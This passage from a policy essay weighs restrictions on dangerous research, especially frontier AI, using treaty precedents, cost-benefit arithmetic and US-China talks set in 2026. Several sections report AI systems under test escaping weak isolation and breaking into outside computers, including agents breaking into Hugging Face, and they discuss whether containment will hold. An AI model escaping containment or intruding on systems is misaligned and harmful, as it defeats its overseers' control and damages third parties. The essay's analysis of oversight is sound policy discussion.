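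Hughes thought governments should combine public funding with regulation. Companies seldom pay to prevent a disaster that may never happen, since hardly anyone will buy the product. In 2004 the American government started Bioshield, a multibillion-dollar programme to encourage drug companies to develop defences against biological weapons, but it struggled to attract them because governments would be almost the only customers. Without public funding, there may be little safety research for careful developers to use, whether or not they face restrictions.

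### Choosing what to slow

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the two approaches in an idea called differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies. Because the aim is to change the order in which inventions arrive, the idea can appeal even to people who think that every possible technology will be built eventually.

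Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 15, and that each year in between carries a 2% chance of disaster. The total risk over those five years is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 9.6%. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years and bringing the defence forward by two would remove that risk, although both would still arrive. Review boards could slow the dangerous technology, and the kind of funding McGinnis wanted could speed up the defence.

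Applying the idea requires knowing which research belongs on which side. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of better communication networks, which might make a hostile AI more dangerous by giving it more machines to attack. But the world may become so connected anyway that further work on networks mostly makes them harder to break into.

Some people think AGI research should wait until researchers know how to make AGI safe. Goertzel and Pitt instead recommended developing advanced AGI sooner, while hardware was still limited and progress would be gradual. They feared that if the world waited, computers would become so powerful that people with little interest in ethics could develop AGI quickly by brute force. Both views are reasonable, and much depends on whether hardware keeps improving during the wait. Berglas once proposed outlawing more powerful processors and destroying existing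 ones, but he later decided that no such restriction could work.

Some research, such as Fouchier's ferret experiments, can be classed as both protective and dangerous. Differential development is easy to apply to vaccines and disease monitoring but much harder to apply to general methods in AI. Given this uncertainty, funding plainly protective work is safer than slowing work that merely looks dangerous, because a funding mistake mostly wastes money, while a mistaken restriction may hold back research that people turn out to need.

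### The danger of a world authority

Someone would also have to decide for every country what to slow. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, the law professor Lerner (2018) objected to the common assumption that global threats need global institutions. Lerner thought that separate and even competing states would usually handle such threats better, and that a single authority could itself become a threat.

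Lerner began with the quality of decisions. Members of a large institution tend to settle on the same view, and those who disagree seldom benefit from being right. One CIA analyst wrote in 1983 that the Soviet Union had problems it could not solve, but very few others shared his view. Separate countries can try different policies and learn from one another's results. Rivalry also makes people work harder. Lerner doubted that anyone would have reached the moon in the 1960s without competition between the United States and the Soviet Union.

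Lerner supports this with some arithmetic. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 65\%$$

He thinks this is much better than the same people would do in one large group. But the same formula describes the unilateralist's curse. If ten independent laboratories each have a 10% chance of releasing a deadly virus, the chance that at least one will is also 65%. Having many teams helps when only one needs to succeed, as in the search for a vaccine, but it increases the danger when a single failure is enough to cause serious harm, as in the creation of dangerous viruses.

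Lerner's best examples, such as NASA's search for dangerous asteroids and the moon landing, all required somebody to do something difficult, whereas a research restriction requires everybody to refrain from the research. The Manhattan Project, which Lerner praises for its speed and clear lines of responsibility, is a more awkward example because it produced nuclear weapons.

Lerner is more convincing on accountability. Voters can remove a national government but not the officials of a world body. People who believe they are saving humanity may also feel entitled to override anyone who disagrees. Lerner warned against exaggerating the danger of a world tyranny, but he wanted it counted among the catastrophic risks because modern technology could make one very hard to overthrow.

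The objection applies most directly to plans like Wilson's, in which an expert body could require every participating state to prohibit a technology. An ordinary treaty transfers less power because each state ratifies it under its own constitution, passes its own laws and can usually withdraw. The right to withdraw protects countries from a bad authority but also makes the restriction easier to escape, so no arrangement can fully protect against both tyranny and defection.

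Lerner proposes voluntary guidelines for AI, like those that biologists adopted at Asilomar in 1975. But earlier in the same article, he doubts that scientists everywhere would give up experiments that promise money and fame when no government forbids them. If he is right, voluntary guidelines fail in the cases where a single careless laboratory could harm everyone.

### Surveillance and lobbying

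A restriction that people can easily evade protects nobody, and preventing evasion may require watching many people. Bostrom himself wrote that the world would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to deal with some inventions capable of destroying civilisation. An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) quotes this and borrows the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" from Julian Sanchez, a privacy policy analyst. Even a well-intentioned government would be building a surveillance system ready for a later tyrant to use.

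Hughes, writing in 2007, did not think inspections alone could avoid this. Dangerous biology needs much smaller buildings than a nuclear weapons programme, and he considered the idea of a "facility" irrelevant to AI. He concluded that monitoring would have to extend throughout the world's information networks. Sotala and Yampolskiy, by contrast, noted that advanced research tends to need large investments, which less elaborate surveillance might detect. Regulators can also watch a few suppliers instead of the whole population, and Bostrom included closely monitored suppliers in his own scheme.

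Other writers have looked for ways to make surveillance less intrusive. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, suggested that machines could inspect secret sites and report only treaty violations. Walker proposed cameras that automatically remove private details from their recordings. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this would fail, because researchers had repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. Hughes put more trust in open societies, where trade unions and civic groups can investigate and raise the alarm. But he thought the main threats came from secret military programmes and groups hidden in closed regimes, which such organisations cannot reach.

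The strength of this objection depends on how small a dangerous project can be. If a project needs a huge computing centre, governments can monitor it without reading private communications, but if a few people with ordinary equipment could do the same work, only very intrusive surveillance would stop them. Many people would reasonably prefer to live with the risk. As methods improve, the same research takes fewer people and less equipment, so the restrictions that are easiest to justify today may become hard to enforce without damaging civil liberties.

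Rule-makers may also write rules for their own benefit. In an article on competition law that Lerner quotes, McGinnis warned that international harmonisation "can become the song of oligarchs", because international officials have more freedom to serve themselves. Hughes reports that many campaign groups complain that the Codex Alimentarius, a UN-backed body that sets voluntary standards for trade in food, consults company representatives far more than public health advocates. Self-interest can also prevent a rule from being adopted at all. Negotiations to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because the United States wanted to protect its companies' secrets and its own biodefence research.

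Leaving research unregulated also serves some interests, so lobbying alone is no reason to prefer having no rules, though it is a reason to check who gains from each provision. An expensive licence suits large companies because their smaller rivals may not be able to afford it, whereas a fixed ceiling on training compute affects the largest developers first. The objection succeeds against a rule that protects established companies without reducing the danger, because such a rule would be worse than none.

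### Have societies ever given up a technology?

Bill McKibben, an American environmental writer, argued that societies can give up a technology and have done so before. China gave up ocean voyages in the 1400s, and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. More recently, Western countries abandoned the insecticide DDT, ozone-depleting chemicals called CFCs, and genetically modified crops. McKibben was writing mainly about genetic engineering, but he thought AGI research should stop as well.

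Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, while AGI probably has none. Genetically modified crops are widely used in the United States.

The point about reversal is weaker than it looks, because people who want time to make a technology safe don't need a renunciation to last for ever, and two centuries would be more than enough. But the way Japan's isolation ended should worry them. In 1853 American warships arrived with guns that Japan could not match, and the country soon had to rearm. A country can keep renouncing a technology only as long as outsiders who haven't renounced it leave that country alone. The crops are a poor test because a European country can refuse to grow them without anyone else's cooperation, whatever American farmers do.

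The point about substitutes is much stronger. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and stay in business, but a country that gives up AGI loses the benefits AGI would have brought. Sotala and Yampolskiy dismissed relinquishment because they found no case in which people had permanently given up a general technology with many uses. They still supported regulation, because states have brought many technologies under international rules and because they thought an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes.

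Hughes argued that biological weapons are not a precedent for relinquishing AGI, because no country gave up vaccines or other peaceful biology along with the weapons. The same history does show that states can agree to renounce a narrow use of a science while keeping the science itself, which is close to what Kurzweil proposed, but it gives little support for stopping a whole field.

### The dispute over AI in 2026

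For a long time, many critics of AI limits said the danger was too remote to deserve attention. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on unlikely futures. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that most people think the risk of a civilisation-threatening asteroid worth studying, though the chance of one striking in the next hundred years is less than 0.1%, and that AGI seemed considerably more likely to arrive in that time. Their argument is a good reason to study the risk from AGI, but restricting research has far greater drawbacks than studying the risk, and needs stronger evidence.

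Some of the evidence became more concrete in 2026, when AI systems under test escaped from poorly isolated environments and broke into outside computer systems. In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a news story based on Reuters, they wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first and to accept independent oversight. They considered voluntary commitments inadequate. A month earlier, six large companies had signed an accord at the White House that has no formal means of enforcement.

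Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field and a prominent critic of such fears, regards the incidents as engineering failures. On this view, developers need better isolation and testing, and the incidents are no reason to stop research. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. But the Act is the law of one bloc, and a system that escapes from a laboratory elsewhere can still attack computers in Europe.

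LeCun's diagnosis is a better argument against a moratorium than against the scientists' letter. Engineers have long dealt with failures by setting standards, reporting accidents and letting outsiders inspect the work, and the scientists are asking for roughly the same measures. If the failures came from badly isolated test environments, rules on isolation would address the cause, and a general halt would give up benefits for little extra safety.

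The two sides differ more deeply over whether isolation will keep working as systems improve. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a consensus among writers on the subject that external constraints might gain time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a true superintelligence. Those writers were reasoning about machines that did not exist. The incidents of 2026 cannot settle the matter either, because a system's escape from a weak enclosure is little evidence of whether it could escape a strong one. Tests of well-built enclosures against increasingly capable systems would be better evidence. If the enclosures held, that would support LeCun's position, but if they failed despite good engineering, that would greatly strengthen the case for limiting the research itself.

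## When a government gains by agreeing to limits

A government gains from agreeing to a limit when the harm it expects to avoid outweighs what it gives up. Moral appeals may sway governments, but this comparison explains much of what they have done in practice. A government has to compare signing with staying outside the agreement, which may be very different from having no agreement at all.

### The break-even point

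Let $c$ be what the limit costs a country and $L$ what a catastrophe would cost it. Let $p_{out}$ be the chance of catastrophe if the country stays outside the agreement, and $p_{in}$ the chance if it joins. Joining pays when

$$(p_{out} - p_{in}) \times L > c$$

Suppose a slowdown in AI would cost a country 2% of one year's output, and a catastrophe would cost it ten years' output. The slowdown then has to cut the probability of catastrophe by at least

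$$\frac{0.02}{10} = 0.002$$

or 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.7% would justify the cost, but cutting it from 1% to 0.9% would not. If the slowdown lasted ten years and cost 2% each year, it would have to cut the risk by about 2 points.

Now suppose the risk is 5% with no agreement, 3% if every other country signs, and 2.9% if this country signs as well. The whole agreement cuts the risk by 2.1 points, more than ten times what would justify the cost. But this country's signature accounts for only 0.1 points, so the country does better by staying out. If its refusal would make all the others give up, however, refusing means a 5% risk, so joining is worth the full 2.1 points. The United States and China are probably both close to this position on AI, since neither is likely to hold back for long if the other doesn't.

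Two ministers who both believe that AI might cause a catastrophe can disagree about a slowdown simply because they estimate the risk differently. Suppose both accept the costs above and agree that a slowdown would remove a tenth of the risk. One thinks the risk is 5%, so she expects a cut of 0.5 percentage points, worth 5% of a year's output, and wants to sign. The other thinks the risk is 1%, expects a cut worth 1% of a year's output, and wants to refuse. At these costs, anyone who puts the risk below 0.2% should refuse even a slowdown that removed it completely. The ministers can't use the frequency of past AI catastrophes to settle their disagreement, because there haven't been any.

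The 2% also leaves out the expected loss from falling behind a rival. Suppose a government thinks that slowing down alone would raise a rival's chance of dominating AI by 5 percentage points, and that this dominance would be as bad as losing five years' output. That adds an expected loss of 25% of a year's output, so the slowdown would have to cut the risk by 2.7 points instead of 0.2 to be worthwhile. If the rival slowed down equally, this extra loss would disappear. A government can therefore sensibly refuse to slow down alone and still want a joint slowdown.

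### Montreal and Kyoto

The United States led the campaign for the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-depleting chemicals, mainly CFCs. But it refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required richer countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Sunstein (2019), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, an article first published in 2007, explains the difference largely by what each treaty offered Americans.

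| United States, billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The same cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are official estimates, in 1985 dollars, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at the time of the treaty. The agency projected that without controls more than five million people would die of skin cancer by 2165, and that halving CFCs would reduce this to about 200,000. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures, which are unofficial and in 1990 dollars, from the work of the academics William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. He used zero as a rough estimate of what the United States would gain by acting alone.

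Official estimates of Kyoto's cost contradicted one another. According to an early analysis in the Clinton administration, the average family would pay $70 to $110 more a year for energy by 2010, while the Department of Energy projected that electricity prices would rise by 20% to 86%. An industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 a year per household, a figure Sunstein considers wildly inflated.

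The Montreal result would hold even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, because the United States would still have had a net gain of about $15 billion. The Kyoto result is less certain, but even Nordhaus and Boyer's lowest estimate of the American cost, $91 billion, was more than seven times the benefit.

On the EPA's figures, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did. The protocol was still valuable because other countries' emissions were growing, so American cuts alone would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50% by 2100 without controls, by 49% if only the United States acted, and by 1.2% under the protocol.

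The cost was low partly because the country had already paid some of it. The EPA had banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and by 1986 American companies were making progress on substitutes. Officials in the Reagan administration still disagreed about strict controls until the president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. This is unusually direct evidence that a cost-benefit calculation influenced a decision.

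Britain resisted controls on CFCs while Imperial Chemical Industries, a large producer, stood to lose exports, but came to favour them more once the company saw a market for substitutes. Poorer countries had less to gain, so the negotiators gave them ten extra years to comply and later set up a fund that began with $400 million. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which made it more expensive to stay out.

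The Kyoto Protocol offered the United States little because it did not limit emissions from China, India or other developing countries. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that the protocol would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Before the negotiations ended, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Many governments that ratified the protocol had easy targets. Russia was allowed to emit as much as it had in 1990, but its emissions had already fallen to about 70% of that level, and it could sell the unused allowance.

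Sunstein concedes that two cases provide little basis for generalising, and that he is describing what officials believed rather than what was true. Later estimates of the damage from climate change were much higher. The table also leaves out the benefits of any stronger treaty that Kyoto might have led to. Magraw (2011), in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, questioned both cost-benefit analysis and Sunstein's account of what motivates governments.

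A commenter on the article raises a more practical problem in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, which is that national totals are a limited guide to what governments do because they don't show who gains and who loses. With ozone, the country's interests came to match those of its main producers because DuPont could sell the replacements for its own CFCs. An AI slowdown would impose large losses on a few companies and their investors, while the people it might save would never know who they were. A slowdown could therefore benefit the country overall and still fail politically.

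### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. No treaty required this, and he did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

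The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, and trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that they could cause casualties over very large areas. But they added little to what American forces could already do. Germs take days to make people ill, their effect depends on the weather, and a contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own side. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads did not need germs to destroy an enemy or to deter a germ attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that he would answer such an attack with nuclear weapons.

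Biological weapons could be worth much more to states that could not afford a nuclear programme than to the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that American research was pioneering a cheap weapon that others could easily copy. If the United States proved that germs worked in war, weaker states would have more reason to acquire them, and the United States would lose some of its advantage in nuclear weapons.

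Nixon also had political reasons for the decision. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army site in Utah that tested nerve gas. By renouncing biological weapons, Nixon could answer some of this criticism while keeping the tear gas, the herbicides and a stock of chemical weapons.

In the formula, $c$ was close to zero, which is why Nixon could act without inspections or a Soviet promise. The Soviet Union later expanded its programme in secret, so the United States gained less safety than it had hoped for, but it could still respond with its nuclear forces. A state that relied on biological weapons as its main deterrent could not have taken the same risk.

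### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered

Most countries that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 faced a harder choice than Nixon's. They promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, while the treaty allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to keep theirs.

In return, each of them got the same promise from its neighbours, with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to check it. For many states, this assurance was probably the largest benefit. If a country builds a bomb because it fears its neighbour, the neighbour may build one too, leaving both less safe after spending a great deal of money.

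Article IV protected peaceful nuclear energy as well as research, and committed all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. In Article VI, every party, including the five nuclear powers, agreed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty also limited how long a bad bargain could last. A state could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, and the members would decide after 25 years whether to continue the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

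Some of the most important inducements came from outside the treaty. West Germany and Japan were under American military protection, so they could forgo nuclear weapons without facing the Soviet Union alone. Even so, West Germany did not ratify until 1975 and Japan until 1976, partly because they wanted assurance that inspections would not hamper their nuclear industries.

India had no such protection. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb in 1964. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join. The other promises have had mixed results. Civilian nuclear technology spread, but the five nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century later. States asked to give up advanced AI while others keep it would have good reason to remember this.

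### How frontier AI compares

In all these cases, the governments that agreed could do without what they gave up. American industry had other chemicals, Nixon had nuclear weapons, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept their reactors. Leaders in Washington do not think they could do without frontier AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times story, reports that President Donald Trump said in November that he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A loss of $3 trillion would be a tenth of America's annual output of roughly $30 trillion, and would raise the break-even point in the example above from 0.2 to 1 percentage point.

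Military fears raise it further. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing would matter" if China pulled ahead in AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Someone who believes this will think almost any chance of losing the race outweighs the benefit of slowing down alone. Nixon was in the opposite position, because he gave up a weapon that could not have decided a war between the great powers.

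The governments that agreed also saw a fairly definite harm to their own people or security. The EPA could estimate the number of skin cancers, though its projections ran to 2165. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for AI. The break-ins by AI systems in 2026 make some kinds of harm easier to imagine, but a finance ministry can't use them to work out whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%.

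These governments could also tolerate cheating by others. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, it could deter a biological attack without having biological weapons itself, and the states that gave up nuclear weapons could rely on inspectors and often on an ally. With AI, a government that kept an agreement while its rival secretly broke it might lose what it was competing for. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Wagman, who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks an agreement could work without trust if cheating were easy enough to detect and left the cheater sufficiently worse off.

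Wagman also points out that neither country gains if it loses control of its own systems. She would have them agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, rather than negotiate a general speed limit. They would slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared.

Agreeing to pause only if warning signs appear would lower the expected cost of an agreement. If a pause costs 2% of a year's output but has only a one-in-five chance of being needed, its expected cost is 0.4%, and the break-even point falls from 0.2 to 0.04 percentage points. Governments that disagree about the danger might also find it easier to sign, since the one that doubts the signs will appear expects no cost. But if the signs appeared, both governments would face the full cost, probably when the technology looked more valuable than ever, and each would have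 a strong reason to argue that the signs were ambiguous.

A general halt to frontier AI therefore fails most of these tests as the two governments currently see things. Narrow limits pass more of them, especially limits on uses that neither government much wants.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The two governments' talks in 2026 have mostly stayed within those narrow limits. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He added that his government would encourage AI, not rein it in.

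Two days later the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, visited the White House and urged safeguards. By 26 September both governments had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

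This contradicts Trump's speech less than it may seem to. A channel for reporting accidents costs almost nothing and takes no capability away from anyone. If it prevented even one dangerous misunderstanding, both countries would gain, without either needing to know whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down.

Bessent described the plan more fully in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, his government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

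Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". This would go beyond an understanding from November 2024, in which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The new understanding is hard to assess because nobody has published a text. VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Much depends on how the word "major" is defined. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and the United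 States is setting up a command for autonomous warfare. A loose definition would let both countries continue with these plans, which makes the promise easy to make but also limits its value.

Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which the United States "must stay ahead". Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety, and he later spoke of "joint guardrails". His tone was softer than at the UN, but he named no rule that would slow development.

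China's statements use warmer language about safety. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters that the Chinese embassy in Washington also called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Neither statement included a proposal to slow development.

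Bessent had said in September that the United States could not pause because "China won't pause". He was predicting what China would do, not reporting a Chinese refusal, since neither government has publicly offered the other a joint slowdown. Victor Gao, of a Chinese think tank, said that China would never let any country dominate AI and was committed to advancing its own leadership. He was not speaking for the government, but his reasoning closely resembles Bessent's. If officials on both sides think this way, each government could be refusing to slow down alone for reasons that would not apply to a joint agreement. Both might also refuse a joint agreement, because each hopes to win.

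On 1 December Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China and was not trying to strangle it, though it still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported his remarks on 3 December, days before Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year. The two countries' armed forces had held talks in November on crisis communications and avoiding unsafe encounters. Like the AI incident channel, such talks can make a clash less likely without limiting what either country builds. As of early December, neither government had announced a limit on AI research.

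## How the case has been put to governments

Governments usually first hear about a danger from outsiders, because the people who understand a new field best are those working in it. Scientists have written privately to heads of government, published warnings, taken posts as official advisers and joined campaigns to win over voters. Some of these efforts changed policy, many failed, and one helped create the weapon that the scientists behind it feared.

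### Private advice to leaders

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when the Nazis came to power, worried that German scientists would build a bomb from uranium. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it. In it they warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs", and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had taken over. They asked Roosevelt to appoint someone to stay in touch with the physicists, speed up their experiments and secure a supply of uranium.

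Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, took the letter to him on 11 October. A new government committee on uranium first met ten days later. The committee provided only $6,000 for experiments, and the work went slowly until British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The letter got the physicists an early hearing, but the British calculations and the war had more influence on what followed.

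Einstein and Szilard's request had been easy to grant, since it cost little and promised protection against an enemy. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark and was advising the Allied bomb project, asked for much more. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb before long, so he wanted the United States and Britain to tell Stalin about the project while the three countries were still allies and try to agree on international control before anyone had used the weapon.

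Winston Churchill saw Bohr in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Roosevelt received him warmly in August and seemed to agree with him. But in September the two leaders signed a memorandum that rejected telling the world about the bomb. It also called for inquiries into Bohr's activities, to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, so secrecy protected less than Churchill thought. Even so, Bohr was asking two wartime leaders to share the secret of a weapon they had almost finished, in the hope of a Soviet promise that nobody had yet discussed with Stalin.

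The Franck report failed a year later. In June 1945 seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote to the US Secretary of War. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control the bomb, and that other countries might catch up with the United States in three or four years. Four physicists on an official panel, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

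The Chicago scientists' forecast of the timing was right, but it didn't help them, because officials could not check it in 1945 and were mainly trying to end the war. Matthew Meselson's private arguments against biological weapons were more successful in 1969, when Nixon would lose almost nothing by giving those weapons up. In these cases, what the scientists asked for mattered more than their connections; Bohr, for example, spoke to both Roosevelt and Churchill in person and got nothing.

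### The ozone warning

The scientists who warned about the ozone layer made their case in public. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, published a calculation about CFCs. These chemicals are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there splits them and releases chlorine (Cl), which destroys ozone ($\text{O}_3$) in two steps:

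$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can start again and destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland called for an end to CFC sprays before anyone had measured any ozone loss, and they took the case to reporters and to Congress. Manufacturers disputed the theory, but many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. An international agreement took another nine years. In that time NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies brought together about 150 scientists for a joint assessment, which gave the negotiators a common account of the problem.

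Evidence continued to influence decisions after the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Molina and Rowland had several advantages over Franck. Other laboratories could test their work because it was public, voters could act on it by changing their deodorant, and governments could begin with the sprays, which were easiest to replace. They also had 13 years between their 1974 paper and the Montreal Protocol. An AI researcher who expects dangerous systems within two or three years can't count on a process that slow.

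### Experts inside government

The political scientist Peter Haas used the ozone case to develop a general theory. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he studied what he called epistemic communities, networks of professionals whose expertise gives them authority on a policy question. Their members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted.

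In Haas's account, officials who don't understand a problem can't tell what is in their country's interest, so they ask experts. Some of these experts become regular advisers or take jobs in ministries and agencies, and shape the options ministers see. If members of the same network do this in several countries, those governments start to define the problem in the same way, which makes agreement easier. In the ozone case, atmospheric scientists worked closely with officials at the EPA, NASA and the UN Environment Programme.

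Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). In the late 1950s a group of American strategists and scientists concluded that missile defences could make both superpowers less safe, because if one side built them, the other would build more missiles to get through. Members of the group joined the Kennedy administration and explained their reasoning to Soviet scientists at private conferences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument when the American defence secretary put it to him in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. Adler's case suggests that a network that begins in one country can later persuade a rival.

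Both studies cover agreements that succeeded, so they don't show how often a well-organised group of experts fails. The influence of expertise is also hard to separate from that of self-interest. Sunstein's figures suggest that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs whatever its scientists thought of the treaty. But the EPA could estimate those gains only because chemists and doctors had told it how much ozone would disappear and how many cancers would follow. In terms of the break-even formula, the experts supplied the probabilities and the size of the loss.

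AI has some of the institutions that Haas described, but not the agreement among experts. Several governments have institutes that test advanced models, and in 2025 the UN set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun about the cause of the problem, what would count as evidence, and the remedy, so a minister who doesn't want to act can cite a famous scientist in support.

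### The appeals over AI in 2026

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The same month, AI agents in a test run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details.

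The UN General Assembly opened the following week. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives an account from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Two days later Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

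Trump had already rejected international control of AI in his speech to the Assembly. On 29 September he hosted the signing of a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These could be useful if the companies carry them out, but the accord has no agreed slowdown or formal means of enforcement.

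The 400 scientists published their letter two weeks later. According to Report, they asked anyone developing or testing models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strict containment standards immediately, while governments prepared formal oversight. They also wanted the proposed register of incidents to become public eventually. Their request was narrower than Amodei's, since a company could follow it without slowing its research much.

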